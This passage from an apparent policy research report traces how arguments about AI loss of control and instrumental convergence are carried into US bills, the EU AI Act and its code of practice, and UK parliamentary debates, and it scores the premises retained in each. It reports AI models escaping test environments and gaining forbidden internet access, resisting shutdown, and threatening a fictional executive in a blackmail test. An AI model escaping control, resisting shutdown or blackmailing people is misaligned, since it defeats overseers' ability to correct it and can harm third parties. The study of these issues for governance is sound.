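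The FRONTIER Act exempts only deception in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, so its item on loss of control would probably apply to the intrusion. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 23 July, two days after the company published its own account. The bill might have made more difference earlier. If the forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team saw in late May already counted as a loss of control, the government would have heard about it more than a month before the intrusion. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether the access counted.

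SB 53 was already in force in July, but its item on loss of control probably did not apply, because there are no reports that the escape injured anyone. The item on deception might have applied if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### Where the texts stood in December 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He then commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* noted that the report was published in 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that largely replaced New York's definitions with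 California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The tables use the version from before these amendments, which is useful for tracing the wording, but developers will have to follow the amended version.

No federal bill discussed here had become law. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Emerging Technology Observatory still listed it as proposed in February 2026. The Kill Switch Act was before the House Homeland Security Committee. LegiScan (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

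Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day and followed it with a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the same service.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three bills on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which addresses the main objection to the July FRONTIER Act. Trahan's revision still sets no binding federal safety standards, so it does not meet the demand in ARI's letter. Obernolte, who led the original version with her, had not joined the new one.

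The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the government could act before anyone lost control of it. In September, Schiff (2026) had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that developers were already losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", which he called "science fiction come to life". He said he had been hearing about the existential threat "for years" from companies and workers in California. This suggests that the argument reached him well before the summer's incidents, although it doesn't show who made it.

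The SAFE AI Act draft goes further than the earlier texts. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Hugging Face was such a third party in July. Hashim and colleagues describe the draft as the first bill to address AI systems that improve themselves. The government could limit how fast capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. That provision covers Good's idea of runaway self-improvement, which the July definitions of loss of control leave out.

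In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs justified the bill by pointing to companies that write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Maloy, of Utah, the only Republican behind any of the three proposals, wanted companies to show that they had done the necessary preparation and states to remain free to set their own safeguards. Hashim and colleagues objected mainly to the delay. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other provisions would take 18 months to begin.

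The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these federal bills that it has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

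## The same arguments in British, European and international texts

### A sentence quoted in Strasbourg

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement of May 2023 begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It gives no cause, probability or remedy, so a politician who quotes it can follow it with almost any policy.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, quoted all 22 words of the warning to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write in *AI going rogue?* that she "literally echoed" the warning, and they treat the speech as a sign that stories of catastrophe are already shaping policy.

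The rest of the speech supports a weaker conclusion, that action is needed soon. Von der Leyen credited the warning to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" (ANSA, 2023), relying on authority much as S. 4214 does. In a passage quoted by Newsio (2023), she added that AI had civilian and military uses and was moving faster than its developers had expected, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. These remarks don't explain how AI could cause extinction. Under the codebook, the remark about speed is at most a changed form of LC1, and the passage contains none of the other premises.

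She then asked the EU to adopt its AI Act quickly, to help create a global panel on AI modelled on the United Nations climate panel, and to open its supercomputers to AI start-ups. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, so the statement cannot have prompted it. Negotiators were still changing the text, though, and Thomas Mangin reported for Agence Europe that they would next meet on 2 October. Canada and France had already announced plans for a similar panel in 2018. The supercomputer offer fits poorly with a warning about extinction, because it would help companies build more AI.

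News reports also altered the argument. Newsio described the statement as an open letter calling for more regulatory scrutiny, but the sentence does not mention regulation. The English version of Mangin's report is a translation from French. The Commission's own text of the speech is a better source for comparing wording.

### Fifteen words from Bletchley

Seven weeks later, 28 countries and the European Union met at a summit on AI safety in England and agreed to the text in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warns that substantial risks could arise "from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with ...". The same 15 words appear in a paragraph of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 110*.

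| | Bletchley Declaration | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shared words | "Substantial risks may arise" | "International approaches" have found a "need to pay attention to risks" |
| The shared words | Identical | Identical |
| Reason for the problem | Capabilities "are not fully understood" and so are hard to predict | None |
| Worst harm mentioned | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | A chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city" or community |

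A run of shared words this long and specific is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and it would pass the ten-word filter that Wilkerson and colleagues used. The declaration probably came first, since the Act's negotiators reached political agreement in December 2023, five weeks after the summit, and the recital attributes the idea to "international approaches". The EU had endorsed the declaration, so its officials knew the wording and had probably seen drafts before the summit. A version of the recital from before November 2023 with the same phrase would suggest that the declaration borrowed from the Act instead.

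Much of the rest of the recital's list follows the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries issued on 30 October 2023. That code also lists models that copy themselves and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The item about copying had already appeared in July 2023, when seven American companies promised the White House that they would consider it when testing their models. One of the reasons behind the European law may therefore have started as a promise by companies the law now regulates.

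Neither the declaration nor the recital explains why an AI system would escape control. "Unintended issues of control" could describe either a system that seizes a power station or a chatbot that misreads an instruction. Coders should therefore mark LC4 as changed, because the problem no longer has to involve seeking power. The declaration comes closest to giving a reason when it says that people do not fully understand these capabilities, but the recital omits this remark. The recital does mention self-replication, which could help a system stay in operation, but does not connect it to the system's goals.

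### From a recital to a risk assessment

The recital cannot create a legal duty, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply.

Three drafts preceded the final code, between November 2024 and March 2025. The first listed loss of control, along with risks such as cyberattacks and large-scale discrimination. The final version drops discrimination from the compulsory list, which has four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

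By then, Bletchley's vague phrase had become a definition that companies could test their models against. A company can check whether people can still "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model by giving it new instructions, trying to change its goals and trying to switch it off. The code also lists possible causes, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. "Human intent" echoes the Bletchley text, and the last two causes resemble instrumental goals that Bostrom named in 2012.

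The code contains more of the research argument than the recital that preceded it, whereas arguments usually lose content as they get closer to law. But it still omits IC3, the claim that the same means help with many different goals. A company can find out whether one model resists shutdown without a theory of why models in general would, but it needs the theory to decide which untested situations to worry about.

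Bengio is one of the people who may have brought the argument into the code. Bareis and colleagues note that he became chair of one of the code's working groups in October 2024, a year after he told American senators how a system might come to protect itself. This is better evidence of access than anything known about Recital 110, but other experts also chaired groups, and many organizations commented on the drafts. A researcher would need the group's marked-up drafts to link Bengio to a particular phrase.

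The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. As adopted, the Act let the Commission fine developers of these models from 2 August 2026 and gave them until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. Most of the Act's other rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

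### What negotiation and translation do to an argument

In the United States, one member's office can choose nearly everything in a bill's findings, which is how S. 4214 came to name ten people and include Hinton's percentage. By contrast, 29 parties, including the United States and China, had to accept the Bletchley text, and the AI Act needed the approval of both the European Parliament and the member states. Governments are more likely to agree on wording that they can read in different ways. The phrase "issues of control" could be acceptable both to a government worried about machines seizing power and to one that only wanted reliable software.

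American definitions can be just as broad, but for a different reason. S. 2938 lists seven alternatives that are each fairly clear, but its drafters joined them with "or", so the definition covers minor disobedience. The European text is broad because the phrase itself is unclear.

Negotiated texts also obscure who carried an argument into them. The EU's drafting manual asks for concise reasons, which leaves no room in a recital for a list of prominent people. Recital 110 therefore cites unnamed "international approaches", which could mean the declaration, the G7 code or both. A researcher who built a discourse network from recitals could record the claims but not the people who made them.

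Translation adds another difficulty, because the Act has 24 official language versions with equal legal force. In French, for example, *contrôle* often means checking or inspection, while *maîtrise* is closer to command of a machine. A reader who saw *contrôle* in this sentence could think of a failed inspection instead of a system that nobody can stop. Courts can compare language versions to settle such doubts. Searching for shared words doesn't work across languages, so researchers need to compare official translations or use embeddings trained on several languages.

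The AI Act's 180 recitals, listed in the unofficial online guide *Recitals*, can affect court cases. Recital 110 contains 15 words from a diplomatic declaration that has no legal force. If a developer argued that "systemic risk" did not include problems of control, a court could cite this recital to reject the argument, and the declaration's wording could help decide the case.

### Superintelligence in the House of Lords

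Speakers in a British debate don't have to agree on their wording, so Hansard can preserve reasoning that a negotiated text would lose. It also contains some unusually direct evidence of who carries arguments into Parliament. When Iqbal Mohamed opened a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, he thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI for their help and encouraged all MPs to read the briefing the group had sent them, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. A researcher could compare that briefing with the speeches.

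The Lords debated superintelligence twice the following month. Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first debate, on 8 January, with a question that repeated the MI5 chief's cautious phrase "potential future risks" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His speech was less cautious. He said AI systems "simply would not allow us to pull the plug out" and recommended the film *Ex Machina* (Westminster Brief). IC4 describes what many systems are likely to do, but Fairfax presented it as what they certainly would do, and the surrounding remarks give no reason for this beyond greater intelligence.

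Lord Hunt opened the second debate, on 29 January. Ten peers, including Hunt, spoke before the minister replied. The table shows some of the closest matches in Hansard to the source premises.

| Speaker | What the speaker said | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Hunt | Each AI company speeds up because its competitors do | LC2 stated |
| Bishop of Hereford | "The greatest minds are capable of the greatest vices" as well as virtues | IC2 stated |
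| Bishop of Hereford | Early examples of "super AI" put their own survival first | IC4 changed |
| Lord Strasburger | Resources and protection from shutdown help a system achieve its long-term goals | IC3 changed |
| Lord Clement-Jones | No method exists to control AI that is smarter than people | LC3 changed |

The bishop's first remark is close to the orthogonality thesis, but it comes from René Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, not from AI research. The bishop mistakenly credited it to Thomas Aquinas. A coder who found IC2 in the speech and credited Bostrom would also be wrong.

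The bishop's second remark probably does come from AI research, since it resembles Anthropic's blackmail test. But the models in that test were not superintelligent, and they threatened a fictional executive, whereas he said they threatened "their programmers".

Strasburger made a less obvious change when he defined misaligned systems as ones "whose goals have been changed" so that they no longer fit human interests. This implies that the goals were right at first and something altered them later, whereas Carlsmith worried that training might never produce the right goals. Someone who accepted Strasburger's definition might guard a finished model against tampering but neglect faults in its training.

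Peers who accepted the danger disagreed about the remedy. Lord Markham, a Conservative, agreed that AI might pursue different objectives from people's, but opposed a one-sided moratorium because North Korea or al-Qaeda could develop superintelligence in secret. He preferred to develop a kill switch and offer it to the world. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and suggested giving the AI Security Institute legal power to test companies' models. These objections concern enforcement, so they would hold even if every premise of the research argument were true.

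Ministers accepted the subject as worth studying but did not promise legislation. A written answer of 3 December 2025, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". On 29 January, Baroness Lloyd told peers that the institute was tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control and that a £15 million fund was supporting alignment research. She declined to speculate about legislation. Five days later, another minister, Lord Leong, said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament).

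### The bill that ControlAI drafted

A Labour backbencher, Alex Sobel, did introduce a bill on 8 September 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI had drawn it up. That is much stronger evidence that ControlAI was a carrier than Hunt's thanks, because it links the group to the bill's text.

Sobel told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". He did not explain why it would resist. He added that nobody knew how to keep such a system under human control, a changed form of LC3, which is only the claim that safe systems are much harder to build. He then moved from people's control over a machine to a nation's control over its own affairs, saying "we need to take back control", the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union, and arguing that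 a truly sovereign country could not allow such AI.

The definition of superintelligence also changed. Sobel's earlier amendment, which would have let a minister order an emergency shutdown, counted a system as superintelligent only if it could compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability (ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). The draft in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* instead covers a system that could seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police.

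This definition doesn't mention intelligence. A narrow hacking program could qualify if it could disable the police, but a system that surpassed every scientist would not qualify if it could not threaten the authorities. The definition is therefore closer to one of loss of control than to the American definitions of superintelligence, which compare a system's abilities with people's.

The draft also lists four "precursor skills" that developers would have to avoid improving: cyberattack, manipulation, acquiring financial resources and developing dangerous technology. The last two resemble two of Bostrom's means, resources and better technology. A separate ban on automated AI research covers Good's runaway self-improvement. The list of skills omits self-replication and resisting shutdown, both of which Sobel's speech emphasized, but a minister could add them later by regulation.

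Bostrom argued that systems with many different goals would be likely to seek resources. The draft treats the ability to acquire resources as a warning sign, regardless of what the system is likely to do with that ability. A company that trained an AI agent to independently raise money and hire staff for a small business could be improving a precursor skill. The draft counts activities designed to improve such a skill as helping to develop superintelligence, an offense for which the maximum sentence is life imprisonment and good intentions are no defense.

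The government opposed the ban but was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November. Pinsent Masons pointed out that such bills very rarely become law because they lack government support and parliamentary time.

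Sobel was promoting a second argument for legislation in the same week. He chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose report of 14 September called for a single AI regulator. Introducing the report in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), he stressed people's right to know when AI is used in decisions about them and to seek redress. If the government later proposed an AI bill, it would not be clear from Sobel's support which of the two arguments had persuaded ministers.

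The campaign continued in the Commons. Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would use a debate on 26 October to seek binding rules and an international agreement. But on 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) also described a debate as still to come, so the date is best taken from Hansard. The word "first" in that title may be inaccurate, since Mohamed had led MPs in a debate on AI safety almost a year earlier.

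British bills do not normally have findings, and ControlAI's draft has only a short statement of purpose. But the draft would require a minister to explain the reasoning to Parliament before making rules on precursor skills. The minister's statement would have to set out how AI development could improve those skills, how each precaution would reduce the risk and what evidence supported that view. The minister would have to review the statement at least every six months.

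## What is lost, what is added and why

People often complain that politicians oversimplify research, and a completed premise table makes that complaint specific enough to check. The table below compares the six premises of instrumental convergence with Bengio's written statement to the Senate in July 2023, Blumenthal's remarks at the same hearing, Lord Strasburger's speech of January 2026, the European code of practice, the findings of S. 4214 and the July 2026 draft of the AI Kill Switch Act. For the code and the draft Act, it covers only the provisions on loss of control.

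| Premise | Bengio | Blumenthal | Strasburger | EU code | S. 4214 | Kill Switch draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC1: the system acts to advance its goals | Stated | Absent | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| IC2: intelligence does not guarantee good goals | Stated | Absent | Changed | Implied | Absent | Implied |
| IC3: the same means help with many goals | Changed | Absent | Changed | Absent | Absent | Absent |
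| IC4: many agents are likely to pursue them | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed | Absent | Changed |
| IC5: the tendency remains unless designers counteract it | Implied | Changed | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| IC6: pursuing those means can harm people | Stated | Changed | Implied | Implied | Absent | Implied |
| **Stated** | **3** | **0** | **1** | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| **Stated or implied** | **4** | **0** | **2** | **3** | **0** | **2** |

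Legal texts contain few explicit claims, so their coding depends on the assumptions behind their duties. For example, the European code includes a duty for companies to look for misalignment in their most capable models. That duty would be pointless if high intelligence guaranteed good goals, so it implies IC2, the claim that it does not.

None of the six texts states IC3, although Bengio comes close. Someone who read only these texts could learn that an AI system may resist shutdown and, from Bengio and Strasburger, that resisting might serve its goals, but not why systems with unrelated goals would behave alike.

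Carlsmith's premises would slightly narrow the gap between the speeches and the legal texts. Hinton's estimate in S. 4214 that AI could wipe people out is a changed form of LC5 because it does not mention power-seeking systems. The Kill Switch draft contains a changed form of LC4 because its definition covers unintended goals unrelated to power.

### Counting premises

The simplest measure is the share of source premises that a later text states:

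share stated = premises stated / premises in the source argument

Bengio's statement scores 3/6 (50 percent), and Strasburger's speech scores 17 percent. These scores measure distance from the source argument, not loss. Nothing suggests that Strasburger worked from Bengio's statement, so the difference between their scores is not evidence of loss.

When a link between two texts is known, a researcher can measure what survived the step:

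retention = premises present in both texts / premises present in the earlier text

Blumenthal had read the written statements before he spoke. He stated or implied none of the four premises that Bengio stated or implied, so his retention is zero. Two of them, IC5 and IC6, appear in his remarks in changed form.

Both formulas treat all premises as equally important. A weighted version gives each premise *i* a weight *w*, and sets *s* to 1 if the text states the premise and 0 if it does not:

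weighted share = Σ *w*(*i*) × *s*(*i*) / Σ *w*(*i*)

If IC3 has a weight of 5 and the others have 1 each, Bengio's score falls from 50 to 30 percent. Someone who thinks IC3 matters less would choose a smaller weight, so it is better to report the result under several sets of weights.

The score also depends on how the researcher divides up the argument and codes each premise. IC3 covers staying in operation, keeping one's goals and gaining abilities or resources. Splitting it into three premises would lower Bengio's score to 3/8, or 38 percent. If IC3 were kept whole and another coder marked his version of it as stated, the score would rise to 67 percent.

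A text can also score high even if its argument fails. One that states five of six premises scores 83 percent, but its conclusion may not follow without the sixth. A score of zero is ambiguous too, because Blumenthal's reversal of IC5 gets the same score as leaving the premise out. The table should therefore always accompany the score.

A bill's low score is weak evidence of how well its sponsor understands a danger, because a politician can explain the danger in one document and leave the explanation out of another. Lieu's August article about the boy sent out for milk states IC1 and gives a changed version of IC3, with one goal and one harmful way to reach it, but his draft Act contains neither.

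### Qualifiers, probabilities, mechanisms and dates

Two texts can contain the same premises and still give readers different impressions of the danger. Coders should therefore record separately whether a text limits its claim, gives a probability, explains how the danger arises (its mechanism) and gives a timeframe. The next table shows these features for the passage in each text that deals most directly with control, and includes Carlsmith's argument for comparison.

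| Passage | Qualifier | Probability | Mechanism | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | "Some", "at least superficially" and others | About 5 percent, later more than 10 | Power helps a system achieve a faulty objective | By 2070 |
| Bengio on survival | Says what may happen | None | The system must stay on to reach its goal | None |
| Blumenthal on resisting shutdown | "In effect" | None | Somebody programmed the resistance | None |
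| Strasburger on resources and shutdown | Says what may happen | None | These means serve the system's long-term goals | None |
| EU code on causes of loss of control | Lists possible causes | None | Names power-seeking but not the reason for it | None |
| S. 4214 on extinction | Gives a chance | 10 to 20 percent | None | None |
| Kill Switch draft's definition | None | None | An unintended goal | None |

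S. 4214 gives a probability that shows how worried Hinton is, but it doesn't describe a mechanism. Strasburger explains what to worry about by describing a mechanism, but gives no probability. Adding the features into one score would make the two texts look alike, although a listener would learn quite different things from them.

All six passages omit the time frame. This matters most for S. 4214, because nobody can check a 10 to 20 percent chance without knowing the period it covers. A date or probability matters less in the Kill Switch draft, because it defines loss of control, and a legal definition does not require a forecast. A law can define burglary, for example, without estimating how many burglaries will occur.

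### Six Senate hearings on AI oversight

Six texts are too few to show whether legislators usually drop qualifiers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied a larger set, the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Bengio and Russell spoke at the second. The other five dealt with general rules, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Across the six hearings, 21 witnesses testified, and the recordings last 15 hours.

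Leach listed the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped their statements and the senators' into broad themes. Most of the coded passages were about three lines long. Leach also wrote memos on the participants' shared ideas about AI and identified three: AI has tremendous potential benefits, its development is inevitable, and American AI serves American values. Leach argues that industry witnesses promoted these ideas and senators adopted them, making it seem unrealistic to slow the technology or limit companies' power.

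Leach finds that senators often dropped the "uncertainty and qualification" in industry testimony about AI's potential benefits and spoke as if the claims had been proven. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help to address climate change and cure cancer, but added that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". Two months later, Blumenthal said without these qualifications that "there are enormously productive uses", and gave curing cancer and technology to help stop climate change as examples.

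This example concerns a promised benefit, so legislators drop qualifiers from optimistic claims as well as warnings. A researcher who studied only risk claims might blame alarmism for the omissions.

Leach's other examples are less clear. Senator Dick Durbin kept both an attribution and a qualifier when he said that he had "heard of" AI's positive potential and that drug companies "could" use it to find treatments. To show that AI is treated as inevitable, Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have been repeating Dally. The order is also reversed for the theme of American values, where Leach quotes the chief executive Rijul Gupta before Senator Chris Coons, although Coons spoke at the first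 hearing and Gupta at the fifth. Senators and executives may have shared these ideas from the start.

The proportion of witnesses who represented industry is also uncertain. Leach writes that industry representatives were "ten of sixteen" participants, but the appendix lists 21 people. Eight have only a current technology industry label. Another five have some other current or former link to the industry, including Bengio and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. The industry share is 38 percent without these five and 62 percent with them. Only the higher figure comes near the abstract's claim that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry, and that figure includes people who had come to criticize the industry.

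Leach writes as a critic of the industry, describes much of its talk as hype and holds that AI models copy patterns instead of learning. This outlook affects how the study classifies some statements. For example, the study treats Russell's estimate that human-level AI could be worth $14 quadrillion as faith in AI's benefits. But Russell called that value "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward", which also expresses LC2, the claim that people have strong incentives to build these systems. A different coding scheme could therefore classify the estimate as part of a warning.

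Leach is the sole author, and the study reports no second coder or agreement score. It also does not count how often each theme appeared. Its quotations show that a senator sometimes dropped a qualifier, but not how often. Two coders could measure this by pairing each senator's statement with the earlier testimony it most resembles and recording which qualifiers the senator kept.

### Retold claims do not always become more certain

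Pei and Jurgens (2021) made this kind of comparison on a large scale for science news. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, they matched findings in news stories with the same findings in the abstracts of scientific papers. The findings sounded less certain in the news stories, contrary to the common view that journalists remove hedges and make findings sound more certain.

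*Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) helps reconcile the two views. It used 1.1 million pairs of findings drawn from all parts of papers. Journalists tended to play down the certainty and strength of findings from abstracts, but they overstated findings from the sections on limitations. Abstracts already present results boldly, so a cautious journalist can easily tone them down, while the more tentative findings deep in a paper leave more room for overstatement.

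The changes also go in both directions. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) found that 15 percent of findings that papers presented as certain became uncertain in news reports and tweets, while 13 percent of uncertain findings became certain. The two percentages have different bases, so if 900 of 1,000 findings were certain to begin with, 135 would become uncertain and only 13 would become certain.

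More often, findings became more general. Krishnamoorthi, for example, said that an AI "chose to save itself", without mentioning that the tests were extreme and that models did so only sometimes. Bengio and Strasburger instead narrowed IC3 from a claim about many goals to a claim about some goals or a single system's goals. General arguments seem to become narrower in retelling, while experimental findings tend to become broader, so researchers should code the two separately.

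Universities and researchers can exaggerate, as journalists and politicians do. *Characterizing the spread of exaggerated news content over social media* (2018) cites research that traced exaggerated health news to universities' own press releases as well as to news agencies. When Omohundro summarized his argument in one sentence, he left out his own proviso that designers might counteract the drives. These studies covered scientific findings in the news and on social media. Senators speak under different pressures, so the percentages can't be applied to hearings.

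The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar gave a broader account of lost qualifiers in *Laboratory Life* (1979), based on Latour's observation of a biology laboratory in California. They described five types of statement, from open speculation to facts so familiar that nobody mentions them. Applied to shutdown, the types would look roughly like this:

1. Some AI systems might resist shutdown.
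2. There is some evidence, though it is weak, that AI systems resist shutdown.
3. Palisade Research reported that AI systems resist shutdown.
4. AI systems resist shutdown.
5. Nobody says it, but a bill requires every system to have an off switch that the system cannot disable.

In Latour and Woolgar's account, a claim becomes an accepted fact when other scientists use it without its qualifiers, usually after a long effort to persuade rivals. In a legislature, a claim can go from type 3 (stated with qualifiers) to type 4 (stated without them) in a single speech, without any rival testing it. Lord Fairfax stated as fact that AI systems "simply would not allow us to pull the plug out", but researchers still disagree about how far that behavior extends and what causes it.

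The fifth type also creates a problem for the premise table. A premise may be absent from a bill because nobody passed it on, or because the drafters thought it too obvious to write down. Earlier speeches and memos from the same office can help tell the two apart. If the office spelled out the premise several times and then stopped, it probably came to take the premise for granted.

### What the law adds

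A bill also contains details that could not have come from the research. Instrumental convergence, for example, concerns agents in general and does not cover who owns them, how large they are or what a company should do by a given date.

| In the research | Added by the law | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A "sufficiently" intelligent system | A threshold | S. 2938 covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations |
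| Agents, with no owner named | A responsible party | The FRONTIER Act puts its duties on developers |
| Designers might counteract the tendency | A duty and a deadline | The Kill Switch draft requires an ability to shut systems down, and some reports within 15 days |
| Harm to human interests | A measurable amount | The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
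| Nothing about punishment | A penalty | The Sanders–Casar ban includes prison terms of up to 20 years |

Some of these additions replace qualifiers. Omohundro and Bostrom could leave "sufficiently intelligent" open because their argument did not depend on an exact level. A company has to know whether a law applies to it, so S. 2938 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. This makes the law easier to enforce, but neither author gives any reason to think that systems start resisting shutdown at that level. The threshold would determine which systems the testing program covers, regardless of whether they always obeyed or disabled their off switches.

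An ordinary premise table leaves out such additions because it has rows only for what the source contains. Researchers can add rows for the threshold, the responsible party, the duty, the deadline and the penalty, and look for a separate source for each. The 72-hour deadline in the FRONTIER Act, for example, came from earlier legislation, not from any theory about AI. A badly chosen threshold is a fault in the law and does not count against the research argument.

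Additions can matter more to a developer than anything the text lost. For example, raising a bill's threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations could exempt a developer, while restoring all six premises to the bill's findings would probably not change what the developer has to do.

### Whether the missing reasoning does harm

A law can work without a theory of why AI systems misbehave. Building codes require smoke alarms without explaining how each fire will start, and an off switch is useful whatever causes the misbehavior. Leaving out the theory may also make the law more durable. If a statute covered only systems that resist shutdown to achieve a goal, and researchers later found that most resistance came from imitating human stories, a court might decide that the statute did not apply.

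Leaving out premises also makes agreement easier, because each of Carlsmith's premises that a bill asserts gives potential supporters another reason to vote against it. At the April roundtable, Robert Atkinson rejected the prediction of extinction, but he could still support a bill that funded safety research without repeating it.

Drafters who don't know the mechanism behind a risk may cover the wrong cases. S. 2938 covers minor disobedience, while the Kill Switch draft's main definition may miss a system that resists shutdown to reach a goal its owner intended. Starting from the mechanism would have made either mistake less likely.

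The mechanism also matters for remedies and tests. A ban on programming systems to resist would not prevent resistance that nobody programmed, and a regulator can't tell from a list of past incidents which new situations to test.

The harm from losing the mechanism depends on the type of provision. A duty to maintain equipment or report an escape can work without it. Definitions, exemptions and tests need it much more, because they determine which systems and situations count. The text can omit the mechanism as long as the people who write and update those provisions understand it.

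Researchers could test this by writing two definitions, one based only on the outcome and one that also requires the system to have acted to prevent correction. Experts would decide in advance which of 20 invented incidents the law should cover. Suppose they choose eight. The first definition might cover all eight but also six of the other 12, while the second covers six of the eight and none of the others. The broader definition might be better for a reporting law, where a false alarm means a few hours of paperwork, but the narrower one would be safer in a law that could send someone to prison.

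Dropping qualifiers can itself cause harm, whether it exaggerates a risk or a benefit. A legislator who hears "might seek power" as "will seek power" could support a ban that the evidence doesn't justify, and one who hears "may one day cure cancer" as a certainty could reject a worthwhile delay.

### Why extinction is hard to sell to the public

Short speeches, negotiated texts and the need for enforceable rules remove parts of an argument. Politicians also have to keep voters' attention, and two experiments found that voters respond poorly to warnings of extinction.

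Rogers (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, describes a randomized trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. The lab tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 British adults. Environmental damage did most to make people willing to act, scoring 100 on the lab's index. Job losses ranked much lower, and extinction came last with 14. The trial measured action as well as stated willingness. The lab also asked people to sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did.

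If the lab divided participants evenly among the arguments, each group had about 315 people. If a quarter of each group signed, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 7 percentage points. A trial of this size can tell apart arguments with very different effects, but not arguments ranked close together. An index running up to 100 also does not show how many more people would sign.

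Rogers adds that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action. That result is weaker than the ranking because the lab assigned arguments at random but could not assign emotions. People already inclined to protest may get angry more easily.

In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for the project, the lab warned that messages that work in an experiment may fail in the real world. It had planned eight conditions and studies in Britain and the United States. The lab's recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, and the article that reports the results urges climate organizers to act on them. The funding and the advocacy are reasons to want another group to repeat the trial, though they do not make the results wrong.

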